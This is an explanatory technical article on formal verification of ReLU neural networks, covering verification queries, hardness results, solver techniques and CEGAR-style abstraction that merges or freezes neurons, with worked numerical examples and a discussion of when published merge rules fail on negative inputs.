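# Abstraction in neural network verification: proving properties on a smaller network

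## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why does size make it hard?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because the set is usually infinite. An image classifier may label a million slightly altered photographs correctly and still mislabel the next one. A proof covers every input in the set, but the work of finding it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Abstraction aims to reduce this work by replacing the network with a smaller one, built so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original.

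### Networks and queries

A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Most verification research concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). If a neuron's sum, including the bias, is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and is "off"; otherwise it outputs the sum unchanged and is "on". The output layer usually has no ReLU.

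*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) illustrates this with a network of one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input reaches the hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and they feed the output with weights 1 and 2. When the input is 3, the hidden neurons have values 3 and 0, so the output is 3. When the input is −3, they have values 0 and 3, so the output is 6. The network therefore computes y = x for positive inputs and y = −2x for negative inputs. Larger ReLU networks also compute a linear function once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed.

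A verification query is a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on its inputs, and Q is a condition on its outputs that describes the unwanted behaviour. The verifier determines whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If one exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT and the desired property holds, because Q is its negation.

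The most common case is local robustness. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, and it correctly classifies one image of a 7. P allows any image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε. Q holds when some other digit scores higher than 7. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates robustness this way, as the claim that a set of constraints has no solution. UNSAT then means that no change within ε makes another digit score higher than 7. This guarantee covers only one image and one ε, so each new image needs its own query.

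Q in this example consists of nine alternatives joined by "or", whereas work on abstraction mostly assumes a network with a single output y and a Q of the form y > c, for some constant c. This assumption loses little generality, because a construction that Elboher and colleagues describe converts the example to that form. For each wrong digit j, we add a neuron that computes ReLU(y_j − y_7), which is positive exactly when digit j outscores digit 7. We then sum the nine results into a new output z, which is greater than 0 if and only if some wrong digit outscores digit 7. The construction adds nine neurons and a sum to a network that already has hundreds or thousands of neurons.

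A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Incomplete verifiers work with a somewhat larger set of outputs than the network can really produce, so they prove some true properties and leave others undecided. A complete verifier under a time limit also leaves queries open, though Tjeng and colleagues point out that it can answer more of them if given more time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved their algorithm sound and complete but ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

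### Why exact answers are expensive

Suppose that P and Q consist of linear inequalities, as they do in the robustness example after the reduction. Once every neuron's on/off state is fixed, the query becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. An exact verifier could therefore solve one linear program for each combination of states. Many neurons are on for every input that P allows, or off for every one, so their states are already fixed. The rest are unstable, and k unstable neurons give up to 2^k combinations. That means up to 1,024 linear programs for 10 unstable neurons, about 10^15 for 50, and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

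There is almost certainly no way around the enumeration that works for every network. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, which people have sought for decades without success. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) corrects flaws in both halves of it. To show that a solution is quick to check, the corrected proof uses the pattern of on/off states as the certificate. Given the right pattern, a single linear program confirms the counterexample.

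The hardness proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to find values for n true/false variables that make all m clauses true, where each clause has the form "this or that or the other". Sälzer and Lange give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs per variable compute ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½), which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x_i is exactly 0 or 1. One more ReLU per clause outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if all three of its parts are false. The network's output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. It can equal n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so a verifier that decides whether the output ever reaches n/2 also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. The whole construction fits in a single hidden layer of 2n + m neurons, so verification is hard even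 for networks without depth. Bounding the number of ReLUs does remove the hardness, which is why shrinking the network is appealing.

Having few input dimensions makes verification only somewhat easier. The on/off patterns divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. For d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, the number of regions grows at most like n^(hd). This is far below 2^k when d and h are small, but the exponent is already 30 for a small network with five inputs and six hidden layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that simply enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3SAT takes exponential time).

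Exact verification can remain hard even without the neatly aligned weights used in such proofs, which may not occur in practice. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 to every weight and bias. He proves that no sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The result concerns the worst starting network an adversary could choose, and he makes no claim about typical trained networks.

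In practice, trained networks have been much easier to verify than the worst case. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because for small ε they could show that a large fraction of those neurons were stable. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, with ε = 0.1, the main solving step took an average of 0.08 seconds and examined about 2 cases. When they computed the bounds on each neuron over all possible images instead of only those within ε of the given one, the averages for the same network rose to 56 seconds and about 650 cases. The number of neurons that the verifier cannot show to be stable is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the total number of neurons. It tends to rise with the size of the network, but also with ε and with the looseness of the bounds.

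### The working parts of a verifier

Exact verifiers grew out of two older kinds of solver. One is the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true/false choices with a specialised procedure for a branch of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. The naive encoding treats each ReLU as an either/or choice, which produces 2^n sub-problems for n ReLUs. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues postpones that choice. It treats the values entering and leaving a ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the query into an "on" case and an "off" case only after the same neuron has needed repair five times. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the state of all the others.

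The other route is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let x be the value entering an unstable neuron, with x known to lie between l and u, and let y be its output. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, these constraints force y = 0, and when a = 1, they force y = x, so together they reproduce the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver can then solve the resulting problem. If a can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is quick to solve but permits some values of y that the real neuron never outputs.

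The way to get l and u that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts from the allowed range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. An example from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how this works and how it falls short. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Its two hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5.

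Each weighted sum lies between −4 and 4, so both neurons are unstable, and a and b each lie between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic then gives −8 ≤ y ≤ 0. Since −8 is below −5, this bound doesn't prove the property, although the property holds by a comfortable margin. For y to reach −8, a and b would both have to be 4, but a is 4 only when the inputs add up to 4, and b only when they add up to −4. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range separately, without accounting for how the two neurons are related.

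The verifier can prove the property by splitting on whether neuron a is on or off. If a is on, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the sum entering b is at most 0, b is off, and y = −a ≥ −4. If a is off, then y = −b ≥ −4. Both cases satisfy y > −5, so the query is UNSAT. The verifier must keep the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when it analyzes the first case. If it only recomputed intervals from the original input ranges, it would still leave b between 0 and 4 and get a lower bound of −8 for y.

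This is a small example of branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases. It takes one, splits it (on the state of a neuron, or by cutting an input range in two) and quickly computes a bound for each half. If the bound rules out a violation, the case is closed. If the verifier finds a concrete input that violates the property, the search ends with SAT. Undecided cases go back on the list. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers that looked quite different at the time fit this scheme, and differ in how they split, how they bound and which case they take next. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools that still combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, using rules of varying sophistication to choose the next split.

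Abstract interpretation is a related technique that is easy to confuse with abstraction because the names are similar. It runs a computation on whole sets of values at once, representing them with simple shapes, such as boxes, that contain every value that can occur. It over-approximates the neurons' values but leaves the network at full size. Its simplest form is interval bound propagation.

### ACAS Xu and MNIST

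One of the two families of networks that recur throughout the literature comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a compact substitute. Katz and colleagues introduced the resulting 45 networks as a test for verifiers. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest score marks the recommended action. The 45 networks correspond to different combinations of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

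The properties are ones an engineer would care about, such as that the network never gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Even networks of this size were hard to verify in 2017. For one property, which caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, Reluplex completed proofs for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time and ran out of time on the other four. For another, it found counterexamples in 35 networks, but inspection showed that they were acceptable behaviour that the property had wrongly excluded. These running times are now outdated. Within the same year, Tjeng and colleagues reported speeds two to three orders of magnitude above Reluplex, though on a different task.

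MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, and there is no single MNIST network. The classifiers in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) take the usual 28 × 28 pixel values between 0 and 1 and output ten scores, one per digit. The hidden layers vary a great deal between networks. Tjeng and colleagues used, among others, one network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one with two layers of 200, and larger convolutional ones, so "verified on MNIST" means little without the architecture and the perturbation size ε. The queries are nearly always about local robustness. A verifier can reasonably split the input ranges of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but not those of an MNIST network, which has 784, and this affects the choice of method. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues are among those who have tested abstraction on both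 families, in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022).

### Abstraction before neural networks

The idea of proving things about a smaller stand-in comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software by exploring every state a system can reach. The number of states multiplies with each added variable, a problem called state explosion. The standard remedy is to merge many states into one abstract state. The merged system can move from one abstract state to another if any original state in the first could move to any original state in the second. It therefore has every behaviour of the original, and usually some extra ones.

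*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses a traffic light to illustrate how merging states can produce a false violation. The light cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the property to check is that it always eventually turns red again, which is true. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, and the merged system can stay there forever. A model checker would report the endless run red, go, go, go and so on as a violation. This is called a spurious counterexample, because the real light can't behave this way.

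Their method, known as CEGAR after the paper's title, automates the response. The tool builds a first abstraction from the program text and checks the property on it. If the property holds, the tool stops. If the check produces a counterexample, the tool determines whether the original system can follow the same run, and reports a real error if it can. Otherwise it splits one of the merged states so that the abstract system no longer allows that run, and checks again. Finding the split that keeps the abstract system as small as possible is NP-hard, so the tool uses a reasonable one instead. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which their ordinary model checker could not handle, the method found a subtle error after three refinements.

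If a property concerns every possible run and holds for the merged system, it also holds for the original, because the original has no runs that the merged system lacks. But a property can hold for the original and fail for the merged system, as the traffic light shows. Elboher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks, merging neurons instead of states so that the smaller network N̄ satisfies N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds the threshold c on the inputs that P allows, then neither does N, so UNSAT for the small network implies UNSAT for the large one. If N̄ does exceed c at some input, N may or may not do so, and one has to evaluate N there to find out.

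## How can a smaller network be built whose output is never below the original's?

Increasing a hidden neuron's value usually has no fixed effect on the output, because it can raise the output through one chain of connections and lower it through another. Elboher and colleagues first rewrite the network so that increasing any given hidden neuron's value can move the output in only one direction. They then merge neurons, choosing the new weights so that no merge lowers the output. The rewriting can make the network four times larger, but merging can then reduce each hidden layer to as few as four neurons. Cohen and colleagues call this method CEGAR-NN.

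### Giving each neuron a single direction

The first step splits neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights. Each hidden neuron becomes two copies with the same incoming weights and bias, so both compute the same value as the original. One copy, labelled "pos", keeps the positive outgoing weights, and the other, labelled "neg", keeps the negative ones. Neurons in the next layer receive the same totals as before, so the network's output does not change.

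The second step splits neurons by their effect on the output y. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value, while the rest of its layer stays fixed, never lowers y. It is "dec" if lowering its value never lowers y. (Elboher and colleagues require y to rise strictly, but a ReLU that is off passes no increase on, and the merging argument needs only the weaker condition.)

The labelling starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards, so every neuron in the next layer already has a label. Raising a pos neuron never lowers any neuron it feeds, because its outgoing weights are positive and ReLU is non-decreasing. This tends to raise y through the inc neurons it feeds and lower y through the dec ones. The pos neuron is therefore split into an inc copy that feeds only inc neurons and a dec copy that feeds only dec neurons. For a neg neuron the labels are reversed. The copy that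 feeds dec neurons is inc, because raising it pushes them down.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a neuron with three outgoing weights: 2 to an inc neuron, 4 to a dec neuron, and −1 to another inc neuron. The four-way scheme splits this neuron into three copies. The weight 2 goes on a pos, inc copy, the weight 4 on a pos, dec copy, and the weight −1 on a neg, dec copy. A neg, inc copy would be needed only if the neuron also had a negative weight to a dec neuron.

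Each neuron becomes at most four copies, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become at most 1,200. Neurons in the last hidden layer don't need to be copied, because each has only one outgoing weight, to y. Such a neuron is pos and inc if that weight is positive, and neg and dec if it is negative.

### The merge, and why it can only raise the output

Two neurons can be merged if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same labels. The new neuron's weights are as follows:

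- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec. The bias follows the same rule.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

Elboher and colleagues assume, without loss of generality, that all biases are zero. Liu and colleagues state the rule for biases.

To see why this works, take two inc neurons with values a and b. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the values they receive from the previous layer, and assume that none of these is negative. Write aₚ and bₚ for the weights on uₚ, and α and β for the biases. Since uₚ ≥ 0, the product max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ is at least aₚ·uₚ. Adding up over all p gives

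Σ max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ + max(α, β) ≥ Σ aₚ·uₚ + α,

and the same holds with bₚ and β on the right. Applying ReLU to both sides preserves the inequality, so the merged neuron's value t is at least a and at least b.

Each neuron in the next layer used to receive r·a + s·b from the pair, where r and s are the outgoing weights. It now receives (r + s)·t, which equals r·t + s·t. The new network therefore gives the same output as the old one would if we replaced both a and b with t. For two inc neurons, neither replacement lowers the neuron's value, so y can't fall and N̄(x) ≥ N(x). For two dec neurons, t is the minimum of a and b, so neither replacement raises the neuron's value, and again y can't fall.

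Elboher and colleagues state this result as a lemma and omit the proof for lack of space, though they give the intuition behind it.

The merge also preserves the labels, so it can be repeated. Two pos neurons have no negative outgoing weights, so the sums of those weights aren't negative either. A pos neuron in the previous layer also doesn't gain a negative weight when the merge replaces two of its outgoing weights with their maximum or minimum. The same reasoning applies to neg neurons. The merged neuron therefore has the same labels as the original pair, and the proof applies to the new network. Merging can continue until no two neurons in a layer share both labels. There are only four combinations of labels, so at most four neurons remain in each layer. Elboher and colleagues call this abstraction to saturation. It leaves at most 24 neurons in the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network.

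Within one group of neurons, the order of merging does not matter, because the final weights are the maximum (or minimum) and the sum over the whole group. Liu and colleagues show that the order does matter between adjacent layers. Suppose v₁ feeds v₃ and v₄ with weights 1 and 4, v₂ feeds them with weights 4 and 1, and all four neurons are inc. If we merge v₃ and v₄ first, the maximum is 4 for both v₁ and v₂, and merging those two gives a weight of 4 + 4 = 8. If we merge v₁ and v₂ first, the sums are 5 and 5, and their maximum is 5. Both networks over-approximate the original, but the second is tighter. This dependence on order also restricts how a tool can undo merges when it refines the network.

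A saturated network's output can be too far above the original's to be useful. For example, if a network has 50 inputs between 0 and 1, a hidden neuron ReLU(xₚ) for each input xₚ, and an output that adds the hidden neurons together, its output never exceeds 50. Merging all the hidden neurons into one gives 50·ReLU(x₁ + … + x₅₀), which can reach 2,500.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

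h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂),  y = h₁ + 2h₂.

Both hidden neurons feed y with positive weights, so both are pos and inc, and we can merge them. The incoming weights become max(2, 1) = 2 for x₁ and max(1, 3) = 3 for x₂. The outgoing weight is 1 + 2 = 3. The merged network is

ȳ = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂).

Both ReLUs in the original network receive sums of at least 0 over the allowed inputs, so y = 4x₁ + 7x₂, with a maximum of 11 at (1, 1). The merged network computes 6x₁ + 9x₂, with a maximum of 15 at the same point. The difference, 2x₁ + 2x₂, is never negative on these inputs. It arises because the merged neuron combines h₁'s weight on x₁ with h₂'s weight on x₂, and neither original neuron has both.

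The merged network's output never exceeds 15, which proves that y ≤ 16 in the original. It cannot prove y ≤ 12, although that also holds in the original, because at (1, 1) the merged network outputs 15 where the original outputs 11. The verifier can therefore return (1, 1) as a spurious counterexample.

### The condition on the inputs

The proof assumed that the values entering the merged neurons are not negative. This is true for every hidden layer after the first, because those layers receive their values from ReLUs. But the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative.

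If the example allows negative inputs, the merged network's output can fall below the original's. At (−1, 1), the original has h₁ = ReLU(−1) = 0 and h₂ = ReLU(2) = 2, so y = 4, while the merged network gives 3·ReLU(−2 + 3) = 3. This happens because merging takes the maximum weight on x₁, and a larger weight makes the sum smaller when x₁ is negative.

This can produce a false proof. Let P be −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ −0.9 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and let Q be y > 4. The merged network reaches at most 3.6, so a verifier would return UNSAT. But the original outputs 4.2 at (−0.9, 1), so the correct answer is SAT. The error can be larger, as in the one-input network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Its two hidden neurons are both pos and inc, so the rule permits merging them, which gives y = 3·ReLU(x). At x = −3 the original outputs 6 and the merged network outputs 0.

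Shifting the inputs repairs the construction. Suppose P guarantees that each input xₚ is at least lₚ. Define zₚ = xₚ − lₚ, which is never negative. A neuron with weights wₚ and bias b can be rewritten exactly in terms of z:

Σ wₚ·xₚ + b = Σ wₚ·zₚ + (b + Σ wₚ·lₚ).

Only the bias has changed. Since zₚ ≥ 0, we can now merge as before, taking the maximum of the weights and the maximum of the new biases for inc neurons, and the minimum of each for dec neurons.

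If both inputs in the example range from −1 to 1, then z₁ = x₁ + 1 and z₂ = x₂ + 1. The two neurons become ReLU(2z₁ + z₂ − 3) and ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂ − 4). The larger bias is −3, so the merged network is 3·ReLU(2z₁ + 3z₂ − 3), or 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2) in the original inputs. At (−1, 1) it outputs 9, which is above the original's 4. The shift makes the network looser elsewhere, giving 21 at (1, 1) where the unshifted version gave 15. For the narrower P that led to the false proof, the same calculation gives 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1), which outputs 6.6 at (−0.9, 1), so the verifier can no longer answer UNSAT.

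Another remedy is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged, which avoids the extra looseness but also gives up any reduction in that layer.

The published descriptions include neither remedy. Elboher and colleagues allow merging in any hidden layer and state their lemma for every x. They mention non-negativity only in a figure caption, where they justify one inequality by noting that x₁ and x₂ are outputs of ReLU neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) uses the same fact in the proof outline of a related lemma. Liu and colleagues state their lemma for each input x, with no condition on its sign, and illustrate it with two neurons connected directly to the inputs. Cohen and colleagues also merge neurons in the first hidden layer in their example, but the input there lies between 20 and 21, so it is non-negative.

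How much this matters depends on the benchmark. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, so they satisfy the condition as long as P does not allow negative pixel values. But two of the five ACAS Xu inputs are angles, which can be negative. The released programs may handle the first hidden layer in a way the papers don't describe, so the reported results may all be correct. But someone who implemented the merge from the papers alone could obtain false proofs.

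The same problem can arise at the output end of the network. The reduction to a single output described earlier adds neurons of the form ReLU(yⱼ − y₇), and the scores yⱼ have not passed through a ReLU, so they can be negative. Suppose y₇ = 3, y₁ = 5 and y₂ = −10. The added neurons for digits 1 and 2 then have values 2 and 0, which sum to 2. Merging them gives 2·ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − y₇) = 0, which is too low. The condition holds again if the added neurons instead take the values in the last hidden layer directly as inputs, which is possible because yⱼ − y₇ is a weighted sum of those values.

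### Two copies instead of four

In the proof, the choice between maximum and minimum depends only on whether the neurons are inc or dec, not on whether they are pos or neg. Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, therefore splits each hidden neuron into at most two copies. The inc copy keeps the positive weights to inc neurons and the negative weights to dec neurons. The dec copy keeps the positive weights to dec neurons and the negative weights to inc neurons.

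The neuron with outgoing weights 2, 4 and −1 now needs two copies rather than three. The inc copy keeps the weight 2, and the dec copy keeps the 4 and the −1. Merging neurons with the same label still preserves that label. For example, two inc neurons both have non-negative weights to any inc neuron and non-positive weights to any dec neuron, so the summed weights have the same signs.

An ACAS Xu network therefore grows from 300 to at most 600 hidden neurons before merging begins, instead of 1,200. Full merging would leave two neurons per layer instead of four, but the bound can be looser because this scheme combines neurons that the other keeps apart. The main benefit comes when a tool stops merging early, because it then needs fewer merges to get back to the original size.

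### Freeze and Propagate

Liu and colleagues add a second way to remove a neuron, called Freeze, which replaces the neuron's value with a constant. Freeze sets an inc neuron to its upper bound and a dec neuron to its lower bound, using bounds computed by bound propagation over the inputs that P allows. This can only raise an inc neuron's value or lower a dec neuron's value, so the output cannot fall.

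A second operation, Propagate, removes a frozen neuron without changing the network's output. If the neuron has the constant value k, then for each outgoing connection with weight w, Propagate adds w·k to the receiving neuron's bias. It then deletes the frozen neuron.

In the worked example, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Freezing it at 3 and propagating the constant gives

ŷ = 3 + 2·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂).

Its maximum is 3 + 2·4 = 11, which is exactly the true maximum. Freezing therefore proves y ≤ 12, which merging could not do, although both methods leave one hidden neuron. The frozen network is not closer to the original everywhere, as the values at the corners of the input range show:

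| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original | Merged | h₁ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | 11 | 15 | 11 |

Merging adds 2x₁ + 2x₂ to the output and freezing adds 3 − 2x₁ − x₂, so freezing is more accurate wherever 4x₁ + 3x₂ > 3. That region includes the corner where y is largest, and the proof of an upper bound depends on that corner.

Liu and colleagues give an example with a larger difference. For one input, the original network outputs 5, the merged network 15 and the frozen network 7. The two merged neurons have weights of 1 and 4 on the first input, so merging changes the neuron with weight 1 a great deal. That neuron ranges only from 0 to 2, so freezing changes it by at most 2.

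In general, freezing a neuron loses little precision when its value varies little over P, and merging two neurons loses little when their incoming weights are nearly the same. Neurons often have narrow ranges in local robustness queries with a small ε. Suppose P allows only inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) in the worked example. Then h₁ lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and freezing it at 1.8 raises the output by at most 0.6. The merged network is the same as before, and its output still exceeds the original's by 1.6 to 2.4 over this region.

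Freezing also works with negative inputs, since the bounds already account for them. But a frozen network is valid only for the P used to compute its bounds, whereas a merged network with non-negative inputs can be reused for any P.

Merging is better than freezing when the output depends on how neurons vary together. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ all equal ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, and let y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, which is always 0. Merging h₁ and h₂ gives 2·ReLU(x) − 2h₃, which is also always 0. Freezing h₁ at 1, its maximum, gives 1 − x, which reaches 1, because h₁ no longer rises and falls with h₃. Freezing every neuron in the last hidden layer would reduce the output to a single number, the same upper bound that interval arithmetic gives from those neurons' bounds.

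### When the bounds are out of date

Merging neurons in one layer can increase the values in later layers, so when the two operations are combined, a bound computed on the original network may no longer hold in the partly merged one. Recomputing the bounds after every step would take too long. Liu and colleagues compute them only once, on the original network, and prove that this is still sound.

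For any sequence of Merge and Freeze steps, they construct another that produces the same final network but does all the freezing first, starting from the last hidden layer and working backwards. Freezing a neuron does not affect the layers before it, so every bound is still valid when the reordered sequence uses it. The merges come afterwards and need no bounds. Each step in this sequence keeps the output at least as high as before, so the final network over-approximates the original. The order in which the tool performed the steps therefore does not affect soundness. A Freeze step may lower the output of the partly merged network, but the final network's output is never below the original's.

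### Choosing what to merge or freeze

Any permitted sequence of merges is sound, so the choice of merges affects only accuracy and size. For each pair of neurons with the same labels, Elboher and colleagues find the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, then merge the pair with the smallest result. In one of their examples, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third, so the first and third are merged. The rule does not use the neurons' outgoing weights or the range of inputs that P allows.

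NARv takes P into account through the bounds. It estimates each neuron's typical value V as the midpoint between its lower and upper bounds and selects the neuron with the smallest V. It then estimates the loss from freezing that neuron and from merging it with each neuron that has the same label, and chooses the smallest. The estimated loss from freezing is the distance between V and the frozen constant, which is half the width of the neuron's range. For merging neurons j and k, the estimate is

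Rⱼ·Vⱼ + Rₖ·Vₖ,

where R is the total change in a neuron's incoming weights divided by the sum of their original absolute values.

These estimates can be misleading, as the worked example shows. With inputs between 0 and 1, h₁ ranges from 0 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 4, so their midpoints are 1.5 and 2. Freezing h₁ has an estimated loss of 1.5. Merging changes h₁'s weights from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so R₁ = 2/3, and h₂'s from (1, 3) to (2, 3), so R₂ = 1/4. The estimated loss is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 2, which is also 1.5. NARv freezes a neuron only if doing so has a strictly lower estimated loss, so it would merge the pair here, even though freezing h₁ proves y ≤ 12 and merging does not. The formulas use only midpoints and incoming weights, so they leave out where the output is largest and the outgoing weights, which determine how much an error in a neuron's value affects the next layer.

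A newer tool, ARVerifier, from *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025), keeps the two-copy preprocessing and the same merge but uses a more detailed measure of similarity. This measure combines the overlap between two neurons' ranges, the difference between their values on a set of sample inputs, and the difference between their incoming weights. It also favours merging in later layers, because an error introduced early can grow as it passes through the rest of the network.

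A tool also has to decide when to stop merging. To stop before saturation, Elboher and colleagues sample a set of inputs that satisfy P and evaluate the abstract network on them after each merge. They stop once the abstract network violates the property on one of the samples. Liu and colleagues use the same rule. ARVerifier replaces the random samples with inputs generated by projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the network closer to an error. These inputs tend to lie near the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, where the effects of excessive merging are likely to appear first.

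## What happens when the smaller network reports a violation that the original does not have?

Elboher and colleagues handle spurious counterexamples by adapting the CEGAR loop from model checking to networks built by merging neurons. They refine the abstract network by undoing some of the merges, which brings it closer to the original.

### The loop and why it ends

For a query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ in which Q is y > c, the procedure has four steps:

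1. Merge neurons of N to build an abstract network N̄.
2. Run the verifier on ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩. If the answer is UNSAT, return UNSAT.
3. If the answer is SAT with counterexample x, compute N(x). If N(x) > c, return SAT and x.
4. Otherwise, split one or more merged neurons and go back to step 2.

The worked example from the previous section can end in any of these ways. On inputs between 0 and 1, the original computes 4x₁ + 7x₂, with a maximum of 11, and the merged network computes 6x₁ + 9x₂, with a maximum of 15. If c = 16, the verifier returns UNSAT in the first round. If c = 10, it may return (1, 1), where the original outputs 11, so the violation is real. But it may also return (1, 0.5), where the merged network outputs 10.5 and the original only 7.5. So a spurious counterexample doesn't show that the property holds, since a real one may exist elsewhere. If c = 12, every counterexample is spurious.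 The network has only one merged neuron, so splitting it restores the original, and the verifier then has to solve the query on the original network, which it could have done at the start.

Step 3 evaluates the original network once, which is much faster than verification. It also makes every SAT answer trustworthy, because the tool has checked the violation on N itself. UNSAT answers are trustworthy as long as the verifier is sound.

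The loop always ends if the verifier always reaches a verdict. All the merging happens in step 1, and each pass through step 4 undoes at least one merge, so eventually none are left. The network is then equivalent to the original, and its counterexamples can't be spurious. Full merging can reduce a preprocessed ACAS Xu network from 1,200 hidden neurons to 24, so a tool that splits off one neuron at a time could need 1,176 passes to undo it. The result would be the preprocessed network, which is larger than N, so at that point it would be better to verify N directly.

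Refinement should also never make the abstract network worse. Elboher and colleagues require the refined network N̄′ to satisfy

N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x)

for every input x. Suppose that the threshold is 4 and that at some input the original outputs 3 and the abstract network outputs 5. If a split lowers the abstract output to 3.5, this input is no longer a counterexample. The right-hand inequality guarantees that later splits can't bring it back.

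The same loop can refine other kinds of approximation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to networks with sigmoid activations, smooth S-shaped curves that a solver for linear constraints cannot represent exactly. The procedure replaces each sigmoid with linear upper and lower bounds, then refines this approximation over several rounds. This simplifies the description of the network but does not merge neurons, so the network stays the same size.

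### Merging everything or stopping early

The loop can start from the fully merged network or from a larger one produced by the sample-input stopping rule. The fully merged network is quick to verify but likely to produce spurious counterexamples, while the larger one takes longer to verify each time but should need fewer rounds. Elboher and colleagues expected the larger starting network to be better.

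Their experiment on ACAS Xu showed the opposite. They ran both versions on the same queries with a 20-hour limit and recorded the total time that Marabou, the underlying verifier, spent on them. Full merging was almost always faster. They suggest that Marabou solved the coarse queries so easily that the extra rounds added little time.

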